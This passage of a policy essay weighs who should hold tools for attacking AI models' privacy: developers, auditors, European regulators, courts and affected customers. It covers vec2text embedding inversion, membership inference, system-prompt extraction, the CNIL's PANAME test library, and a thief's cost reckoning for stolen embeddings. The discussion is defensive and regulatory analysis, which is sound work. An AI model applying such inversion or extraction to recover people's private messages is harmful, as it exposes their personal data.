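Developers can run these attacks better than anyone else. They have the weights and know which records they trained on, so they can measure a test's true and false positive rates, which an outsider would have to estimate. They also have the most to gain from a weak test. The embedding model GTR-base looked very vulnerable in one vec2text experiment and fairly safe in another, largely because the second experiment used a less thorough tool. A developer could therefore get a reassuring result without falsifying anything, by stopping the attack early.

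### Auditors and the access they need

An outside auditor has less reason to stop early but usually has much less access to the model. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Casper and colleagues observed that recent audits of leading AI systems had mostly relied on asking questions and reading the answers, and argued that this is not enough. An auditor without the weights can try only a tiny share of possible inputs, while someone with the weights can search for the inputs most likely to cause trouble. It is also hard to tell from outputs alone whether a safe answer came from the model or from a filter placed after it. An auditor who finds a fault this way often can't identify its cause, which gives the developer little help in fixing it.

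Casper and colleagues also want auditors to see documents, code and training data. Published work on inversion supports their view that internal access is valuable, since Microsoft's backdoor scanner needs the model's files and SODA needs the weights.

Developers worry that an auditor who has a model's weights could leak them. Casper and colleagues discuss several safeguards. The auditor could send an analysis to the developer, which would run it on its own computers and return the results without releasing the weights. She could work at the developer's offices, on machines it controls. Contracts could also bind her to secrecy, as they do financial auditors. All of these have drawbacks. For example, if the developer runs the analysis, it can see what she is looking for, and a contract only punishes a leak after it happens.

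These safeguards protect the developer's property, but the insurer's customers need a separate rule about what the auditor puts into the model. She can look for a backdoor using invented messages, so the hidden states she collects contain nobody's medical history. She needs a real message only when the dispute concerns a particular conversation, and then asking for the log is usually better.

Accreditation could also include a test of the auditor's competence. The accrediting body could give her a set of models, some with planted backdoors or training records and some without, and count both what she finds and what she wrongly reports. It should repeat the test periodically, because a tool that works on one generation of models may fail on the next.

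Useful findings also come from people no company hired, such as the users who uncovered Grok's instructions. Such people take a legal risk, since many companies' terms forbid reverse engineering and OpenEvidence went to court over questions put to its chatbot. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre and colleagues asked AI companies to promise not to sue researchers for testing their products in good faith, or suspend the researchers' accounts for it. Some companies already ran access programmes for researchers, but Longpre and colleagues thought these too narrow and too dependent on the companies.

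A safe harbour of this kind works well for system prompts, because the company that makes the promise also owns the secret. It works less well for other people's data, because the insurer can promise not to sue a researcher who reconstructs a customer's message but can't waive the customer's right to object. The protection should therefore cover researchers who recover system prompts or test records they planted themselves, and require them to stop and report the fault if someone else's details appear.

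According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), a law signed in July 2026 makes Illinois the first US state to require large frontier developers, the companies that build the most advanced models, to undergo annual independent audits from 2028. The requirement might cover the insurer's provider, but probably not the insurer, which wrote the instruction about the goodwill fund and may have fine-tuned the chatbot on customers' messages. An auditor can also be fully independent of a company and still see only what its chatbot prints.

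### Regulators and the European test for anonymity

A European data protection authority can order a company to hand over records, so it seldom needs to reconstruct a prompt. Inversion still matters to it because a developer's duties under the GDPR depend partly on whether an attack on the developer's model would succeed.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, issued *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) in December 2024 after a request from Ireland. The GDPR does not apply to anonymous information, but the EDPB decided that models trained on personal data cannot always count as anonymous. Authorities must assess each model individually. A model counts as anonymous only if both the likelihood of "direct (including probabilistic) extraction of personal data" about people in the training data and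 "the likelihood of obtaining, intentionally or not, such personal data from queries" are insignificant "for any data subject", meaning any person the data describe.

The assessment has to consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. Which means are likely depends on their cost, the time they take, the available technology, the training data, and any extra information an attacker might have. A model that anyone can download may therefore need tougher tests than one that only a few employees can use.

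The phrase "for any data subject" makes the test strict. A leak that exposed one customer in a thousand would hardly affect an average such as the AUC, but the model would fail. It is also hard to show by sampling that nobody is exposed. Suppose the insurer trained on 100,000 messages, picks 1,000 of them at random, attacks the model and recovers none. If an attack could recover a share *p* of all the messages, the chance of such a clean result would be about

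(1 − *p*)<sup>1000</sup>

This falls to 5% when *p* is 0.3%. The insurer could then be 95% confident only that the attack would recover fewer than about 300 of the 100,000 messages.

The EDPB adds that passing tests against well-known attacks is evidence of resistance only to those attacks. It lists tests that authorities might look for, including membership inference, model inversion, reconstruction, and checks on whether the model repeats its training data.

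The list is only a guide, so the Opinion doesn't require every developer to run every attack. But the developer has to prove its claim. If an authority can't confirm from the documents that the developer took effective measures to make the model anonymous, it can conclude that the developer has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance. In practice, a developer that wants its model to fall outside the GDPR will nearly always have to attack it or pay someone else to. A general ban on these tools would prevent companies from producing the evidence that authorities expect under the law.

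The EDPB considers that if a developer used personal data unlawfully in training but then made the model anonymous, the earlier breach should not affect whether running the model is lawful. If the model still contains personal data, another company that deploys it should have checked that the developer didn't obtain or use the data unlawfully. The insurer, which rents its model, would therefore want to know whether the model is anonymous. The developer benefits if the model is judged anonymous, so an authority shouldn't rely on tests that only the developer has seen.

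### Hamburg's contrary view

Hamburg's data protection commissioner (HmbBfDI) had taken nearly the opposite position in July 2024. Its *Discussion Paper* (2024) argues that large language models store no personal data, so merely keeping one doesn't count as processing such data. The GDPR still covers the training and the finished chatbot's inputs and outputs.

The paper illustrates its argument with an invented person, Mia Müller. A typical model splits her name into the tokens "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", none of which contains information about her. In training, the model learns that "ller" often follows "Mü", just as "he" sometimes does in "Mühe", the German word for effort. Hamburg regards these as patterns in the language rather than facts about a woman. The paper calls the learned relationships "embeddings", but they belong to the model as a whole, so the argument doesn't cover the embedding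 that an insurer stores for one customer's message.

This is a fair description of most of what a model learns. It is less convincing when a model reliably completes one person's name with her address, because the learned relationships then lead to a fact about her. The EDPB answers that information can relate to a person even when its encoding hides the connection. When opening a consultation in July 2025, Germany's federal commissioner also said that language models can reproduce personal information from their training data word for word (BfDI, 2025), a problem that Hamburg's account plays down.

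Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI) had considered privacy attacks and thought they proved little. A model may produce a true statement about someone by coincidence, and checking where it came from requires the training data, which outsiders rarely have. European case law counts a means of identification only if it is lawful and doesn't take disproportionate effort. The HmbBfDI thought privacy attacks might fail both conditions, since they take expertise and money and may require breaking through technical protections.

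The point about effort has become weaker as better tools have spread, and it never applied well to developers, who already have the training data and may lawfully attack their own models. The disagreement about lawfulness is deeper. Hamburg would leave out anything the law forbids, while the EDPB wants developers to consider unintended third parties who might gain access to the model. Hamburg's reading keeps a company from being responsible for every imaginable crime, but it doesn't protect the customer from the thieves she is worried about, because it assumes nobody will break the law.

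The two authorities also treat membership inference differently. Hamburg correctly notes that it shows only that a record was probably used in training, and extracts nothing from the model. But the EDPB has good reason to include the test, because a record's presence in the training data can by itself reveal a person's diagnosis.

### How France decides when to attack a model

France's data protection authority, the CNIL, has turned the EDPB's test into a procedure in *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026). The procedure starts with signs that a model may have memorised personal data. The training data may contain names, exact birth dates, records of unusual people, or many copies of the same record. The model may have many parameters for the amount of data, or fit its training data too closely. Other signs are fine-tuning on personal data, training without differential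 privacy, a model that generates text, and successful attacks on similar models.

One strong warning sign can be enough to require attack tests. The CNIL gives the example of a model that predicts lung cancer from patients' location and lifestyle. If only a few patients come from one part of the region, the model might reveal whether they have cancer, so the developer must test it. The absence of warning signs proves nothing by itself, so the developer then has to look more closely.

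The insurer's fine-tuned chatbot would show several of these signs. The messages contain names, some describe rare illnesses, and the chatbot writes text that resembles its training data. The CNIL would expect the insurer to try easy attacks before harder ones.

The CNIL describes a hospital that trains a language model on public text and then fine-tunes it on medical reports, after replacing the patients' names. Simple questions make the model repeat some of the public text. The hospital can stop there and treat the medical reports as equally easy to extract, or it can try harder attacks to find out how exposed the reports are. If it stops, it must accept stricter duties, but it avoids trying to reconstruct its patients' records. This matters for who should hold inversion tools, because anyone willing to assume the worst about a model needs fewer attacks.

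A developer can also add protections, such as output filters and access limits, around a model that is not anonymous. If these make extraction unlikely enough, using the whole system may fall outside the GDPR. The CNIL requires attack tests in every such case, and in most cases for a model alone. It also recommends sharing the evidence with the companies that use the system, which would let the insurer check its provider's claim.

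The CNIL tells developers to review the result regularly, since a new attack may succeed where older ones failed. If someone then extracts personal data, the developer may have to report a breach to the CNIL within 72 hours and inform the people affected. A developer that tested properly and could not have foreseen the new attack may not be at fault, but in serious cases the CNIL can still make it retrain or withdraw the model. Developers therefore have a reason to keep testing after release, and they need to hear about new attacks quickly.

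### PANAME

Until recently, a small company that wanted to follow this procedure had to search a large academic literature and adapt experimental code. In June 2025, the CNIL's *PANAME* (2025) announced an 18-month project to build a standard set of tests. PEReN, a French government unit with expertise in digital regulation, led most of the programming. ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency, contributed its knowledge of attacks on computer systems, and IPoP, a project led by the research institute Inria, provided scientific direction. The CNIL managed the project and handled the legal work.

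The CNIL's *Appel à manifestation d’intérêt (AMI) : Test de la librairie PANAME* (2026), open in March 2026, invited companies, laboratories and public bodies in the EU to test the library on their own models, without pay. Participants had to use models and data they had obtained lawfully, work in a secure environment, limit access to authorised people and keep a record of what they did. They also had to ensure that nobody based a decision about an individual on the results. Most of these conditions would suit anyone who uses inversion tools on real people's data.

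The call also warned that the tests may themselves count as processing personal data. The insurer might have to handle customers' messages again to prove that its chatbot doesn't contain them. During the trial, the CNIL was prepared to treat this as scientific research, which the GDPR presumes compatible with the purpose for which the data was collected. A company that runs the same tests as a routine check can't assume that this reasoning covers it.

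Lausson (2026), in *C'est quoi PANAME, ce nouvel outil français qui attaque les IA*, reported that the partners released the first version of PANAME as open-source software on 7 December 2026. They had promised to open it "in whole or in part". Data Governance Signal's *CNIL, Inria, PEReN and ANSSI release PANAME* lists the library as generally available, so people no longer need the partners to select them as testers before they can use it.

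The library covers an audit from connecting to the model to writing the report. It includes membership inference, data reconstruction and attribute inference (working out a missing fact about a person), and it can run with or without access to a model's internals. About 30 companies tried it before the release. The partners warn that a clean result can't rule out a leak, so the insurer could use such a result as part of its evidence but not as a certificate.

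PANAME lets the regulator repeat a developer's tests and lets the developer find problems first. It also weakens Hamburg's argument about disproportionate effort, because the partners built it to reduce the effort such tests take. A thief can download the library as easily as an auditor, but he would still need access to a model and, for a membership test, a copy of the record he wanted to check.

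Some people may dislike a state cybersecurity agency helping to build tools that recover personal data. Open code lets them see what the tools can do, but it doesn't show which models the agency tests or what data it keeps. To show this, the agency would have to log its tests and let an independent body inspect the logs.

### Courts and the ChatGPT conversations

Courts have the least need for inversion because they can order a company to produce its records. In November 2025, in the copyright case that The New York Times and other publishers brought against OpenAI, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to produce a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations after removing details that identified the users. The publishers wanted to study how ChatGPT used their journalism in its replies.

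OpenAI said that more than 99.99% of the 20 million conversations had nothing to do with the case, which would leave at most about 2,000 relevant ones. It offered to search the sample and hand over only those. Wang rejected the offer, partly because conversations that reproduced no articles could still bear on OpenAI's fair use defence. In January 2026, District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order. He pointed out that users had given their messages to OpenAI voluntarily, unlike people whose phone calls are secretly recorded.

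The sample could show how often ChatGPT reproduced articles for ordinary users, which matters to the publishers' claim that ChatGPT replaces their websites. No inversion tool can measure this frequency, because only real conversations reveal it. An attack on the model could at most show that ChatGPT is able to reproduce an article.

This reduced the privacy of users who had no part in the dispute. A protective order limited who could see the conversations, and removing names and contact details helps, but a long account of an illness or a divorce may still identify someone to a reader who knows the family. If the process missed identifying details in one conversation in a thousand, 20,000 conversations would still identify someone. An earlier order in the same case had also made OpenAI keep conversations it would otherwise have deleted, including some that users had deleted themselves. This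 requirement ended for new conversations in September 2025.

Testing a model can therefore be more private than searching records. If the only question is whether a model has memorised a newspaper's articles, an expert can test it with those articles without reading anyone's conversations. A judge could ask for that test first and order disclosure of conversations only if the case depends on how people used the chatbot. If conversations are needed, a neutral expert could search them and report the totals, so that the opposing lawyers see only the relevant conversations.

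Courts would need neutral experts for inversion too, because each side has an interest in choosing the tool. A newspaper might present a positive membership test as proof that a model was trained on its article, though such tests are often unreliable for a single text. A developer might present a failed attack as proof that the model wasn't. An expert appointed by the judge could first test the method on records that both sides know were or weren't in the training data, then use it on the disputed ones.

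### People whose data are at stake

The customer who wrote about her husband's epilepsy can ask the insurer for a copy of her messages under the GDPR. If the insurer answers honestly, she gets her exact words without an inversion tool. Even the HmbBfDI accepts that people can demand access to a chatbot's inputs and outputs, or ask for their deletion, though it holds that these rights don't extend to the model itself. Under the EDPB's approach, the rights could extend to the model if it turned out not to be anonymous.

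She might want to check the insurer's answer herself, especially if it denied having trained on her message. Downloading PANAME wouldn't help her much, because she would probably need log-probabilities that the insurer doesn't show its customers, and a result for one short message would usually be too weak to settle the question.

Giving every customer that access would also help people who pretend to be affected, such as an employer who has obtained a copy of the message. The insurer could check the identity of anyone who asks for a test, but that wouldn't help the husband. Although his wife can prove that she wrote the message, he can't prove much beyond being the person it describes.

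It would work better if a regulator or consumer association collected requests and tested many messages at once. Evidence about a group is stronger than evidence about one text, and the published finding need not name anyone in the group. A customer would learn whether her insurer had trained on messages like hers, and the insurer would not have to open its model to 100,000 people.

If a test did find her details in an open-weight model, other models might contain them too. The CNIL's *AI* (2026) explains that people can download such a model, alter it, combine it with others and publish the result. The CNIL offers a tool for exploring which models derive from which. It could help her or a regulator find other models that may contain her details, but it can't remove copies from other people's computers.

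### Publishing the tools

The best argument for letting everyone have inversion tools is that defenders learn from them. Before vec2text, a company could believe in good faith that it was safe to send customers' embeddings to an outside supplier. OpenAI closed a gap in its interface because researchers had found a way to exploit it and told the company. If only a few specialists know about a risk, an insurer can't protect itself and its customers can't demand protection.

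Secrecy would also be hard to maintain. Researchers have already published most of the methods, and a small team can train vec2text for a commercial embedding model within days. A ban on sharing tools would mostly stop companies and universities that obey the law, while criminals and hostile governments could build their own. Auditors in small firms would suffer most, because they have the fewest resources to rebuild the tools from the papers.

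Publication also makes the tools' failures easier to find. Seputis and colleagues could recheck vec2text's results only where its developers had released the trained models. A regulator who relied on a secret tool would have trouble defending the tool's findings, since the accused company could reasonably question them.

People who favour restriction reply that inversion differs from an ordinary software flaw. When a researcher publishes a flaw in a program, the maker can fix it and users can install the fix. Nobody can fix a database of embeddings that a thief has already copied, and every improvement in the tools exposes more of the text behind it. Open-weight models that have memorised personal data present the same problem. If publishing an inversion tool was a mistake, nobody can take back the tool or the text it has exposed.

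A ready-made tool can also turn an unprofitable theft into a profitable one. Suppose a thief has 200,000 embeddings, can recover 1% of the messages, and expects to make £1 from each one he recovers. If trying each embedding costs half a penny, he spends £1,000 to make £2,000, leaving him with £1,000. He would lose £4,000 if he first had to spend £5,000 building the tool, but he keeps the £1,000 if he can download it. Publication makes less difference to a thief with millions of embeddings, or to a government, because either could easily justify the initial cost.

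The case for openness is strongest for knowledge of how an attack works and how often it succeeds, because defenders need it and it is hard to contain. The case is weaker for a finished tool trained to invert one company's current product, since that saves a thief the most work. Researchers who build one could warn the company first, publish the method and results, and let other researchers apply for the trained tool. Delaying publication is worthwhile only if someone uses the time, for example to delete old embeddings or change an interface, and it doesn't help people if thieves have already copied their data.

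### Prompts, embeddings and training data

Tools for extracting system prompts need the fewest restrictions. Anyone can question a public chatbot, the secrets in a prompt are usually commercial, and the deployer can rewrite a prompt that leaks. A legal safe harbour for good-faith questioning would probably help more than a licence to use particular tools, and a company could still sue a competitor who used false credentials.

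Customers' messages need much tighter control. The provider and the insurer already have the text, and a court or regulator can order them to produce it. An outsider who reconstructs a message from hidden states gains little that a lawful request could not supply, and bypasses the safeguards that come with one. The exception is when the log no longer exists but the hidden states do. Even then, someone independent should reconstruct the messages, under a court's supervision and only for one named conversation.

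For embeddings, controlling access to the database matters more than controlling access to the inversion tool. The insurer should test its own embedding model with invented messages to find out how much a thief could recover. A hired auditor can use the same messages and never needs a copy of the real database. A regulator hardly needs inversion either, because it can check the insurer's records to see whether embeddings were kept after the text was deleted. Few honest users would therefore lose anything if researchers shared trained tools for current commercial embedding models only on request.

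A wider range of groups should hold the tools that test what a model was trained on. Under European law, developers are expected to attack their own models, and someone else has to be able to repeat the tests. Publishers also need tests for the markers they have planted in their articles, and they can run some of these without handling anyone's private records. A test becomes dangerous when someone combines it with a sensitive record and access to the model, so controls should apply to the records and the access. When a regulator tests a hospital's model, it can publish the finding for the whole set of records, keep individual patients' scores confidential, and delete those scores once the case is over.
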